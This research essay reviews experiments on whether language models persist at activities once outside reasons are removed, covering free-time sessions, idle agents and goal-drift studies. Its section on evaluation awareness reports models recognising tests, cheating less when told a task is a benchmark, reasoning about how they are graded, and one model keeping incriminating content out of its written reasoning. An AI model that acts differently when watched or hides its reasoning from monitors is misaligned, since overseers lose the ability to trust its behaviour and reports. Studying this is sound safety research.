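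Deci's experimenter also told students that they could do as they liked. But he presented the break as an accident of the schedule, so a student could spend it staring out of the window without failing at a task. The model's only task is to respond to the offer of free time, so doing nothing could count as failure.

The rest of a prompt can steer the model further. Szeider's prompt told the model that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and "must proactively choose what to explore". A model that followed this closely would keep moving to new topics, so using the prompt after a set of puzzles would probably reduce the persistence a researcher measured. In one run, the model also received a description of what the experimenter hoped to see. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the operator about its purpose, and the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate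 whatever interests it.

Human experiments have a milder version of this problem. *What can we learn from free exploration lab experiments?*, a researcher's notes on a related design, describes sessions in which people choose an activity, work on it for as long as they like, and then pick another or end the experiment. According to the notes, removing pay does not remove every outside motive. A conscientious participant, for example, may follow the instructions more closely than one who came for the money. One remedy proposed in the notes is to measure such lasting traits separately and account for them.

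A researcher could measure how closely a model follows instructions on unrelated tasks. They could also vary the wording of the offer, for example by saying only that the session will stay open for a while. If the model keeps doing puzzles under very different wordings, no single phrase is likely to be responsible. But some text always has to start the free period, and probably no text is neutral.

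### Measuring persistence

The natural measure in a free-choice session with a model is the share of free steps it spends on the earlier activity, where a step might be one turn or one tool use. A high share is hard to interpret by itself. A model might spend half its free steps on number puzzles because it has just been doing them, or because it does them whenever it has the chance.

To separate these possibilities, the researcher runs a second set of sessions in which the model first does a different activity. The two activities, A and B, should match in length, format, difficulty and how often the model succeeds. The free period, including the opening message and the options, should be the same in both. Net persistence is then:

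net persistence = share of free steps on A after doing A − share of free steps on A after doing B

In this example with invented numbers, activity A is number puzzles and activity B is word puzzles. A researcher runs 50 sessions after each activity, with ten free steps per session, so each row covers 500 free steps.

| Earlier activity | Number puzzles | Word puzzles | Web | Nothing, after an exit |
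|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles (A) | 210 | 60 | 130 | 100 |
| Word puzzles (B) | 90 | 150 | 140 | 120 |

The model spends 210 of 500 free steps (42%) on number puzzles after doing number puzzles. After word puzzles, it spends 90 of 500 (18%) on them.

net persistence for number puzzles = 42% − 18% = 24 percentage points

So having just done number puzzles adds about two and a half steps of them to a ten-step session. In the same table, the figure for word puzzles is 30% − 12% = 18 points. The model in this example tends to carry on with either activity, and only the 6-point difference between the two figures could reflect something particular to number puzzles. Both figures could be positive because of conversational continuation, which means continuing an activity because the text so far makes more of the same likely.

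The 24 points are also less certain than 1,000 steps might suggest. Steps within a session depend on one another, since a model that has started a puzzle in step three will probably still be on puzzles in step four. The researcher should therefore calculate one share for each session and treat the session as the unit. Suppose that these shares have a standard deviation of 35 points in both groups. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary if the researcher repeated the experiment, is then:

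√(35²/50 + 35²/50) = 7 points

That puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 10 to 38 points. Treating every step as independent would make the interval less than half as wide and overstate the precision of the estimate. The 6-point gap between number puzzles and word puzzles is much too small to establish with 100 sessions.

Subtraction can hide how often a model chooses an activity. If another model spends 60% of its free steps on number puzzles no matter what it did before, its net persistence is zero, even though it chooses number puzzles more than the model in the table does. In a person, we would take that as a sign of keen interest. Net persistence measures only what doing the activity adds, so a researcher should report both shares and the difference.

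### Steps, tokens and runs that hit a limit

Deci measured how many seconds people spent on the puzzle instead of on alternatives such as reading *The New Yorker*. A language model has no natural equivalent to those seconds, and the result can depend on which unit is used. Suppose a model writes and solves one puzzle in a single step of 900 tokens, then makes three web searches of 100 tokens each. The puzzle takes up 25% of its steps but 75% of its tokens.

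In Szeider's runs, the same number of cycles produced very different amounts of text. Over ten cycles, the average amount of response text ranged from about 45,000 characters for Grok 4 to 83,000 for Claude Sonnet 4. Activity per cycle also varied, with Claude Opus 4.1 averaging more than four uses of its memory and message tools and o3 averaging about two. Szeider also gave the models different token limits, ranging from 1,200 to 4,096, so comparing models by text length would partly compare their settings.

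In their forced-choice experiments, Wang and colleagues measured effort in tokens, including any reasoning the model wrote before its answer, though they acknowledge that this is only a proxy. For free-choice persistence, it makes sense to count in whatever unit limits the session. If a model has ten steps, each step it uses on puzzles is one it can't use on something else, however many tokens the step contains. Reporting token shares too would show whether a model returns to the old activity for only a few steps but writes a lot in each.

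Researchers also have to decide how to score sessions that end early. Suppose a session allows ten steps and each puzzle takes one step. One model solves two puzzles and exits, and another solves eight and exits. Dividing the steps spent on puzzles by the steps used gives both models a score of 100%. Dividing by the steps available gives 20% and 80%. The second method counts the steps left after an exit as time spent off the puzzles, as Deci would have treated the time after a student put the puzzle down and did nothing.

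Long sessions raise the opposite problem, because a limit can cut off a model that would have continued. In five invented sessions, for example, the model leaves the puzzles after 2, 3 and 5 steps and is still working on them at the ten-step limit in the other two. Counting those two as ten steps gives an average of 6, but the true average could be anything above that. Leaving them out would be worse, because it would discard the most persistent runs and lower the average to 3.3. The median is reliable here because it is 5 however long the two unfinished sessions would have lasted.

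Limits can also distort comparisons between models. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to use more of their ten turns, so a low limit would probably hide more persistence in these models than in weaker ones. The researchers note that a longer session might lead to different choices.

### When the model may know that it is a test

Deci's one-way window worked because the students had a plausible reason to think they were alone. Szeider's prompt similarly described the final response in each cycle as a private note from the model to itself, not meant for a user, although Szeider logged everything. A model has little reason to treat its text as private, since it works by producing text for someone else's software. The realistic aim is to keep it from treating the free period as a test.

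It has become difficult to give a model a free-choice period that it doesn't recognise as part of a test. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested is called evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked them which were which. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models and people both did better when the transcripts showed a model using tools, as it would in a session with several activities. Later that year, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and sometimes told the researchers so.

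Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that in automated safety tests, the model voiced some suspicion that it was being tested in about 6% of transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. Anthropic also looked for suspicion that the model did not voice. In one method, it compared the model's internal activity on prompts that describe a test with its activity on similar prompts that don't, then searched for the same pattern elsewhere. In another, it asked the model afterwards how likely a transcript was to be a test.

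An internal pattern in Sonnet 5 and the model's own ratings both distinguished wholly invented scenarios from real use. Only the ratings distinguished real use from scenarios that Anthropic had built from real coding sessions. A model is therefore most likely to recognise a free-choice session as artificial if the session is made from scratch. Few ordinary users put a model in an empty computing environment and offer it free time. A free period added to the end of a realistic piece of work would be more convincing.

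Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic reports only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a finding about the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its test transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The 43% is not comparable with the 6% for Sonnet 5, because it is based on internal readings and counts cases with this link to a choice. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little idea of how the choices changed or by how much.

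A small experiment tested this more directly for a different behaviour, cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the 27-point drop for Fable 5.2 is larger than the 24-point effect in the invented example above.

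Wang and colleagues argue that a model that suspects a test can see an obvious right answer when the test is about cheating, but not when it must choose between riddles and web pages, as in their forced-choice experiments. They add that the model had to carry out the task it picked, so its choice had consequences either way. Both points help, but they are weaker for a free-choice test. A model that has just finished a set of puzzles and is then offered free time, with more puzzles among the options, has good clues to what the researcher is measuring. Its training text includes a lot of psychology, quite possibly with accounts of Deci's experiment. It might continue with the puzzles because persistence looks like the interesting result, or move on to show independence.

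Researchers can look for this in the reasoning that many models write before they act. One kind of passage to look for is what OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Finding such passages in a free-choice session would be a good reason to analyse that session separately. Their absence would be weaker evidence, because OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

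Subtracting the share of A in sessions that began with activity B removes any effect of suspicion that is the same in both groups. It does not remove a tendency to please by continuing whichever activity the model has just done, because that would raise the share of A only after A. To check for this, a researcher could use peralice's method and run the whole experiment twice, with and without a line that identifies it as a study of free choice. If net persistence changes, the size of the change is a rough estimate of how much an audience affects that model's choices. If it stays the same, either the audience makes little difference or the model recognised the study without the line.

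## What do models do when no task is set?

Several researchers have left language models without a task and recorded what the models did. Some spent a whole session on one project, some wrote about their own nature, and many reread the same few files until the session ended. Researchers measuring persistence need to know these defaults, because a model that continues an activity may only be doing what it would have done anyway.

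### Projects, self-experiments and philosophy

The most elaborate behaviour comes from Szeider's loop, in which six models ran three times each, for ten cycles at a time, with no way to stop. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| What the model did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Built projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Ran experiments on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
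| Philosophised about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

In one of the project runs, o3 started from the way ants find routes by laying scent trails. It proposed an algorithm that adds a "negative" scent to mark routes to avoid, worked out the mathematics and designed an experiment. It then wrote a Python program for the experiment, although it could not run code. It spent the last cycle checking the program by reasoning through it and found four bugs.

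Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to predict its own behaviour. It wrote that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its own notes instead. It then revised the experiment to predict only the kind of action it would take. Opus 4.1 began one run with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once its owners have replaced every plank. The model applied the puzzle to itself and went on to theories of consciousness.

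GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 each showed the same pattern in all three runs. To see how surprising that is, suppose we dealt the 18 labels out to the models at random. There are 816 ways to draw three labels from 18, and 74 of them give three of a kind:

chance that a given model gets three matching labels = (35 + 4 + 35) / 816 ≈ 0.09

By chance, we would expect an average of about 0.5 matches among the six models. Three matched, so the models probably have different defaults. But Szeider drew the three patterns from the same runs that the table sorts into them, and the boundaries between the patterns are loose. In the Grok 4 run that counts as a project, for example, the model built a system for simulating emotions.

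The software also ran at a low temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Low temperatures make repeated runs more alike. This can't fully explain the consistency, because Grok 4 ran at zero, the lowest possible setting, and still produced all three patterns.

In 11 of the 18 runs the model made itself the main subject, and the set-up may have encouraged this. Besides asking for exploration, the prompt described the agent as existing in cycles, keeping memories between them and being able to write to the operator who hosted it. The model had no files to read and no web to search, so its own situation was one of the few subjects it had been given. GPT-5 and o3 built projects every time with the same prompt, so the prompt alone does not explain the self-examination.

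The operator had some influence too. When the operator questioned a connection Opus 4.1 had drawn to Gödel's theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof, the model switched from philosophical analogies to scientific theories. GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 sent fewer than 2.5 messages per run on average and produced all seven project runs, while the other three models sent more than five messages per run. Conversation may have led those three to reflect, or they may have asked more because they were already inclined to reflect.

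In *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, a lecture about these runs, Szeider (2026) says they have no task, goal or audience, so "whatever emerges comes from the model". That is too strong, because an operator answers the model and its prompt includes a request to explore.

### Free time with and without tools

Wang and colleagues gave the same 20 models two kinds of freedom. In the first, each model wrote 20 essays from a prompt that began "Write about anything you want" and left topic, format and style open. Llama 3.3 70B, itself one of the 20 models, then labelled the tone of each essay in its own words. It labelled 336 of the 400 essays (84%) contemplative. The next most common labels were whimsical (19 essays) and lyrical (17). Few essays informed or instructed the reader, although most of what models write in ordinary use does.

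The essays were more alike in tone than in subject. Memory was the most common subject, with 38 essays, followed by attention with 28, together about a sixth of the total. Other subjects included silence, stillness and imperfection.

The 84% figure depends on the vocabulary of a single labeller. "Contemplative" suits almost any reflective essay, and a labeller using more specific labels might have divided the same essays into several groups. The prompt also still asked for a piece of writing, so the result shows what models write when they may write anything, but not whether they would rather do something else. The result is consistent with the study's forced-choice part, where models preferred questions that invite such writing.

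In the second setting, the free-time sessions, the models had a command line, web access and a way to exit. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures, such as the Mandelbrot set (a fractal) and Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many neighbours they have). GPT 5.4 read astronomy news instead.

An informal experiment gave a similar result. In a March 2026 blog post, *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Changkun describes repeatedly giving coding agents a clean computer and no goal. Claude built the Game of Life every time, and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do app every time.

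This shows a stable preference rather than persistence, because each session started from nothing and Claude was not returning to a program it had worked on before. Someone with no memory of yesterday might likewise pick up the same magazine every morning. That would show that they preferred it, but not how long they would keep reading or whether being paid to read it would put them off.

More capable models were more active when no task was set. Across the 20 models, scores on a general capability index correlated at 0.66 with the number of turns used and at 0.65 with the number of tool calls. When Wang and colleagues substituted six other indicators of capability, including release date, the correlation with turns stayed between 0.62 and 0.69. Essay length correlated less strongly with capability, at 0.43 on the main index and between 0.13 and 0.40 on the other indicators.

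Wang and colleagues interpret the extra activity as a sign that capable models seek out some tasks and put more effort into them. Skill could produce much the same correlation, because the weaker models' trouble with the tools would shorten their sessions even if every model were equally inclined to continue. The more capable models also spread their activity over more separate topics within a session, with a correlation of 0.56, although they used more turns and so had more room for them.

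### Reading without acting

Most of the ten models tested in *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) did far less. In each session, a model had access to one of four folders of invented records from a public service, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables. It could list, read and write files, run restricted Python code, or end the session with a "finish" action. Otherwise the session ended after 50 turns or at a time limit. Nothing in the folder changed unless the model changed it, so no new file or message could prompt it to act.

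Three of the prompts left the choice open: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." A fourth gave the model an explicit task, which was to write a short file summarising the directory. With 15 runs for each combination of model, folder and prompt, there were 2,400 runs, of which 1,800 were open-ended. Those 1,800 ended as follows:

| Outcome | Share of open-ended runs |
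|---|---|
| Idle | 80.3% |
| Read at least five record files, then finished | 2.7% |
| Wrote only boilerplate | 6.3% |
| Wrote something that agreed with the records | 9.3% |
| Wrote something that contradicted the records | 1.4% |

A run counts as "idle" here if the model wrote no file and continued until it reached the turn or time limit, so an idle model could have been active for 50 turns. Idle models were usually reading. The model opened the records in 96.9% of open-ended runs, but each folder held only nine to eleven files beyond the introductory ones, so a model that read one per turn would run out of new material long before the run ended.

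Many models then read the same files again. Models spent 27.3% of all turns in the 2,400 runs re-reading files and 7.9% reading records for the first time. In one run, Mistral Small repeated its actions for 50 turns and ended by re-reading the introductory file it had opened on the first turn.

Kozachek and Srivastava also counted the runs in which the model created an artifact, such as a file, or set itself a task. This happened in 18.7% of open-ended runs and 86.0% of runs with the explicit task. Models opened the records in only half of the explicit-task runs, so they often wrote the summary without reading the records.

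On average, the ten models produced something in 18.7% of their open-ended runs, but few had rates close to that average. Apertus 8B, a small open model, produced something in 90% of its runs, while Gemma 3 12B never did. Apertus, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5 7B together accounted for 93% of the productive runs. The other six models produced something in about 2% of theirs. More than half of Apertus's open-ended runs produced only boilerplate, so a high rate did not always indicate useful work.

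Each model wrote a short thought with every action, and in 32.4% of open-ended runs it wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no action for asking anyone, so Kozachek and Srivastava counted a model that would have asked a question as having done nothing. Asking may have been sensible. A temp left alone in a town hall and told to do as they liked might well read the files and wait for someone to come back, and few employers would want them to revise the budget.

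The comparison with an empty workspace partly supports this reading. In 750 earlier open-ended runs without public-service records, the same ten models said they needed an instruction only 1.2% of the time. But they produced something in 16.0% of those runs, close to the 18.7% with records, so requests for instructions did not come with a large fall in output. In 51.7% of the open-ended runs with records, the model wrote nothing and said neither that it needed an instruction nor that the files should stay as they were. Caution may explain some of the inactivity, but these runs show no direct sign of it.

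### How much the wording matters

A direct comparison of prompts comes from *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world in which agents, all running on the same language model, move around a grid. They must find food to survive, and they can reproduce, send messages and leave written notes, or artifacts, for others to read. The experimenters kept the rules the same but changed the last few lines of the prompt. One version added nothing after the rules. Another told the agents that they had no set goal and were "free to choose your own goals", and a third said that they were "driven by a desire to create and innovate". These are the averages over five runs of each:

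| Ending of the prompt | Artifacts per agent | How long the population lasted (timesteps) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 2.33 | 1,590 |
| No set goal | 5.31 | 1,671 |
| Driven to create | 9.62 | 108 |

Agents told that they had no goal made more than twice as many artifacts as agents told nothing. The statement also listed possible goals, including exploring, cooperating and competing, and encouraged the agents to discover how the world worked. A model could easily treat the list as suggestions. Agents given the creative ending made still more artifacts but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations died out soon after 100 timesteps, the maximum lifespan of a single agent.

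Such a crowded world, where agents compete for food and read each other's notes, is a long way from a single model in an empty session. Kozachek and Srivastava tested wording in their simpler setting, with two of their models and four new versions of the open-ended prompts. Added up over the four folders, the number of runs out of 40 that produced something was:

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
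|---|---|---|
| "Do whatever you would like to do." | 38 | 1 |
| "It is entirely up to you what you do." | 35 | 5 |
| "No task has been assigned to you." | 17 | 2 |
| "There is currently no task for you to complete." | 32 | 6 |

The last two prompts mean the same thing, yet Llama produced something almost twice as often with one as with the other. The gap of 15 runs in 40 is too large to attribute to chance. The models' statements also varied with the prompt. In the college folder, Qwen said it needed an instruction in all of its runs under one of the first two prompts and in none under the other.

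Even so, Llama was far more productive than Qwen with every wording, but neither model had a single rate of activity that a researcher could call natural. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that set its own tasks while still taking prompts and feedback from a user. That agent was also sensitive to the design of its prompt, and it tended to give itself repetitive tasks.

A broader hint had surprisingly little effect. Kozachek and Srivastava ran another 600 sessions with the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." The nine models they could run as before produced something in 19% of these sessions, compared with 17% under the open-ended prompts. So telling most of these models that there was work to find did not lead them to do it, although they could write a summary when asked.

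The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4 in these sessions. It wrote a file in 90% of them, while only one of the other nine models did so in more than 27%. In 97% of its sessions, Sonnet 4.5 also said that it needed an instruction, so a model can say this and still go ahead without one.

### Why the results differ

The three main studies differ in almost every part of their design:

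| | Szeider | Wang and colleagues (with tools) | Kozachek and Srivastava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | No task, but explore | "You have some free time" | "Do what you want." and two others |
| Available activities | Notes, messages to an operator | Commands, web search, web pages | Reading and writing files, Python |
| Exit action | None | "Done" tool | "Finish" action |
| Length | Exactly 10 cycles | Up to 10 turns | Up to 50 turns |
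| Models | Six leading models of 2025 | 20, from weak to leading | Ten, mostly small or older |
| Earlier activity that had ended | None | None | None |

The choice of models must account for some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues found that capable models did more, and the models Kozachek and Srivastava tested were weak by the standards of late 2026. On the index that Wang and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 37, DeepSeek V3 scores 16 and Llama 3.1 8B scores 12. The smaller models' inactivity is therefore a poor guide to what current leading models would do with the same folder.

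But the same model behaved quite differently in two of these studies. In Szeider's loop, Claude Sonnet 4 filled all ten cycles with philosophy or experiments on itself. In Kozachek and Srivastava's folders, when it produced something, it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and ended the session. The loop had no exit and fed the model its own plans, whereas the folders had limited material and a way to leave.

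Llama 3.1 8B behaved differently in the two studies. When Wang and colleagues gave it free time, it often had trouble with the tools and quit early. In Kozachek and Srivastava's sessions it hardly ever used the exit, and when prompted to see what needed doing, it ended only one run in 60. If session length were the measure of persistence, Llama would seem to give up easily in the first study and almost never in the second.

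Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. If GPT 5.4 read astronomy news until its turns ran out and saved nothing, Wang and colleagues would record a session of web research, while Kozachek and Srivastava would classify it as idle. Szeider's philosophical runs would also score low on a count based on files, because they mainly produced reflection.

### Defaults without persistence

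Kozachek and Srivastava's open-ended runs, like the sessions in the other two studies, began with no earlier task to continue, so they show default behaviour rather than persistence. Szeider's models could work on a project for many cycles, but they had chosen it themselves during the free period, and nobody had removed a reason for doing it.

One run with the explicit task looks more like persistence. Asked to summarise a directory, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a summary and then rewrote it until all 50 turns had gone, while DeepSeek V3 finished in three. A student who kept improving a solved puzzle through the whole break in Deci's experiment would seem absorbed in it, but would also know that the experimenter had left and that the break was free. Llama still had the instruction to write a summary in its prompt at every turn, and nobody had told it that the work was done, so the run shows that it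 failed to stop but not that it chose to continue.

The same caution applies to the idle runs. With no task, GPT-4.1 mini typically worked through the files for all 50 turns, which would give it a very high score for time spent on an activity. But 62% of its open-ended runs included a statement that it needed an instruction. This makes it a poor example of a model absorbed in its work, whatever caused it to keep reading.

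These defaults are still useful as a baseline. When given free time, Opus 4.6 often writes programs like the Game of Life, even if nobody has mentioned it. So if a researcher asks it to program the Game of Life, then ends the task and offers it free time, and it writes another program of this kind, the earlier task may not be the reason. Net persistence corrects for this by subtracting how often the model writes such programs after a different activity.

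## Do models keep at an activity once the outside reason has gone?

Nobody appears to have published the complete free-choice test on a language model, but several studies include part of it. A few others test whether anything affects a model the way payment affects a person.

### After an instruction ends

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a simulation in which a model manages a fund's shares and receives a temporary goal. For example, its instructions might tell it to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, as a step towards its main goal of cutting carbon emissions. Once the fund reached that size, the model no longer had a reason to chase profit, and it had to notice this and change course. The researchers were looking for early signs of intrinsification, their term for an AI system adopting as a permanent goal something it first pursued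 only as a means. All four models they tested, which are now old, had more trouble changing course when the temporary phase was longer.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on newer models. In one, each model traded for profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote its original instructions to make minimising emissions the goal, and let it trade for 10 more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept trading for profit, although Sonnet 4.5 switched when it could reason before acting.

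Those two models continued after the original reason had gone, but this was not a free choice, because a new instruction told them to do something else. They may not have detected the change, since the researchers edited the old instructions without announcing it. They also had a new outside reason to continue, because in each phase the simulation sent the model news and messages with arguments against its current goal. During the last ten steps, those arguments favored profit.

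Another difficulty is that Menon and colleagues scored models by the shares they held, so old shares that a model never sold counted as sticking to the old goal. In a related test, several models put all their new money into the right shares but left the old ones alone. A student who leaves puzzle pieces on the table has not kept working on the puzzle, and a free-choice test should likewise count only what the model does during the free period.

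### Filling fishing nets

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals within a game. In each of 300 rounds, the game offers the player some crab, some octopus and some fish, and the player adds one of the three to a net. A full net scores a point. The net can hold only one kind of animal, so a player who switches from crab to octopus loses all the crab.

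The game comes from an experiment on people by Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. To say whether a player stays with an animal for too long, the researchers first had to work out when switching pays. Suppose a net holds 33 and already contains 20 crab, and the current offers are 2 crab or 6 octopus. If the offers stayed the same, the player would need:

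rounds to fill the net with crab = (33 − 20) / 2 = 6.5, so 7 rounds

rounds to fill the net with octopus = 33 / 6 = 5.5, so 6 rounds

Switching would be a round quicker, even though it would waste 20 crab. In the real game the offers drift, and each has a 10% chance per round of jumping suddenly. Holton and colleagues therefore had a program simulate many possible futures and estimate how much the player would gain by abandoning the current animal.

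They then compared this estimated gain with what each player did. The indifference point is the gain at which a player is equally likely to stay or switch. It is zero for an ideal player, who switches as soon as switching pays. A positive figure means that the player holds on too long, and a negative one that the player gives up too early. Molinaro and colleagues ran each model 40 times and compared it with Holton and colleagues' healthy participants:

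| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Fewer than people |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Gemini and Qwen persisted about as long as people did, and GPT-5 persisted longer. Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each. The game shuffled the order of the offers every round, so Sonnet 4.5 was not just picking the first on the list. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, switched too often. It also often gave answers that were not among the options, so some of its switches may have been mistakes.

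Even the match between Qwen and people is less close than it looks. When Qwen switched, it picked the best alternative less often than people did, which helps explain why it filled fewer nets. People also varied much more than the runs of any one model, so forty runs of Gemini are more like one person playing forty times than like forty people.

None of this is free-choice persistence, because the prompt told the model to score as many points as possible and the points counted until the last round. The indifference point is also weak evidence of interest, since a player can be reluctant to throw away 20 crabs without being interested in crab. Holton and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to switch as the net filled up, which resembles the pull of an unfinished task. Patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain persisted less and did better at the game as a result.

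A fairer measure of interest would use only the first choice after each full net, when the player has nothing to lose by switching. If a model kept returning to crab when the three offers were equally good, an unfinished net could not explain it.

Molinaro and colleagues' main experiment comes a little closer to this. Players chose which of six potions to brew, tried to find the recipe, and then chose again. Human participants earned nothing extra for learning recipes, and there was no mention of points in the models' prompt. People chose the same potion as before 54% of the time. In a version with acrobatic moves instead of potions, Gemini repeated its previous choice 60% of the time, Qwen 94%, Sonnet 4.5 96% and GPT-5 99%.

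GPT-5's repetition does not look much like curiosity. About 95% of its attempts succeeded, but it got only a quarter right in a final test on all the moves, so it had mostly been performing a move it already knew. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played the potion game in a web browser as a person would. It repeated its choice 84% of the time, although only 27% of its attempts worked. Both models stayed with an activity that nobody was paying them for, but the researchers had set the game, and the models had to choose a potion or a move in each trial.

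### Retrying a failed payment

In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) measured persistence by counting how many times a model tried an impossible task before giving up. A user asked the model to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient, but the command for sending money always returned an error. The researchers ran 50 sessions for each recipient and left out the refusals. In one session, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to pay The Humane League, an animal charity, three times. It waited 30 seconds after the first failure and 60 after the second, then reported the problem and asked the user what to do.

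All three models that Betley and colleagues tested tried harder for some recipients than for others. The researchers also asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how much it would like a donation to each recipient. The correlation between these ratings and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three correlations are positive, but with only 15 or 16 recipients, those for GPT-5.5 and Gemini could each be due to chance.

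In another condition, the user let the model choose the recipient. Opus 4.8 and Gemini tried more often then than for any recipient the user had named, even though the named recipients included the ones they chose. Gemini was still trying in 68% of these sessions when the researchers stopped them at 300 turns, after about 149 attempts. For GPT-5.5, free choice ranked ninth out of 15.

The result for Opus 4.8 and Gemini brings to mind de Charms's idea that people want to feel they are the origin of their own actions. But it may have a simpler explanation, such as the different wording of the request. A model that can choose could also try a second recipient after failing with the first, and so make more attempts without being more committed.

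Unlike the fishing game, this experiment let the model stop at any time and used requests that differed only in the recipient. A general habit of following instructions therefore can't explain why the model tried harder for some recipients than for others. But the user still wanted the money sent, and some of the error messages recommended retrying. And a model that keeps trying because it favours a charity is extrinsically motivated, even if that preference is its own, because it is acting for the sake of the donation.

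A researcher could make the experiment more like a free-choice test by having the user cancel the request after a few failures. But a model that continued then would be trying to spend the user's money without permission. Puzzles are a better activity for the test because a model that continues with them does no harm.

The three studies compare with the free-choice design as follows:

| | Menon and colleagues | Molinaro and colleagues (nets) | Betley and colleagues |
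|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Trading for profit | Filling a net with one animal | Retrying a payment |
| Has the outside reason ended? | Yes, but a new instruction replaces it | No, points still count | No, the user still wants it done |
| Other things to do | Buying other shares | Collecting other animals | Waiting, or reporting back |
| Can the model stop early? | No | No | Yes |

### Rewards promised in the prompt

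None of these studies gave a model a reward and then took it away. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that does this and then measures what the model does with free time. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) borrows several measures from psychology. Its models choose one of two tasks, do it and then rate their own motivation, but the study doesn't withdraw a reward or give them a free period.

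A researcher who wanted to look for an undermining effect could promise the reward in the prompt, for example ten points for each puzzle. Some things would be easier than they were for Deci. He needed a first session because students differ in how much they like puzzles, whereas a researcher can start every session with an identical copy of the model. The effect is then a single subtraction:

undermining = share of free steps on puzzles after unrewarded puzzles − share after puzzles with a promised reward, since withdrawn

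A positive figure would match the human finding. The researcher would also need a third group that receives the points as a surprise at the end, like the nursery children who got an unexpected certificate. If persistence fell in that group too, merely mentioning points might be the cause. The researcher should tell all three groups in the same words that the task is over, because "there are no more points" can sound like a polite request to stop.

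In people, a reward first gives a reason to work and then undermines interest, so it matters whether a promised reward gives a model any reason to work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with rewards that models seemed to prefer. They asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings were consistent and correctly predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices.

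Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models, which did not see the promise, judged which of the two entries was better.

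Zhou and Ackerman made the same comparison with three other changes to the prompt. The table gives the average share of decided comparisons won by the first version named:

| Comparison | Share won | Model-and-task pairs with a reliable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
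| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | Entries were worse on average |

The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, and the judges noticed, so neither a lack of ability nor insensitive judging explains why promising preferred outcomes did not improve the work. Larger differences in preference did not help, and on the essays neither did letting the models reason first. Even a promise to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but the promises had some effect, since harmful outcomes made their work worse. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the leading models of the time, so the result may not hold for those.

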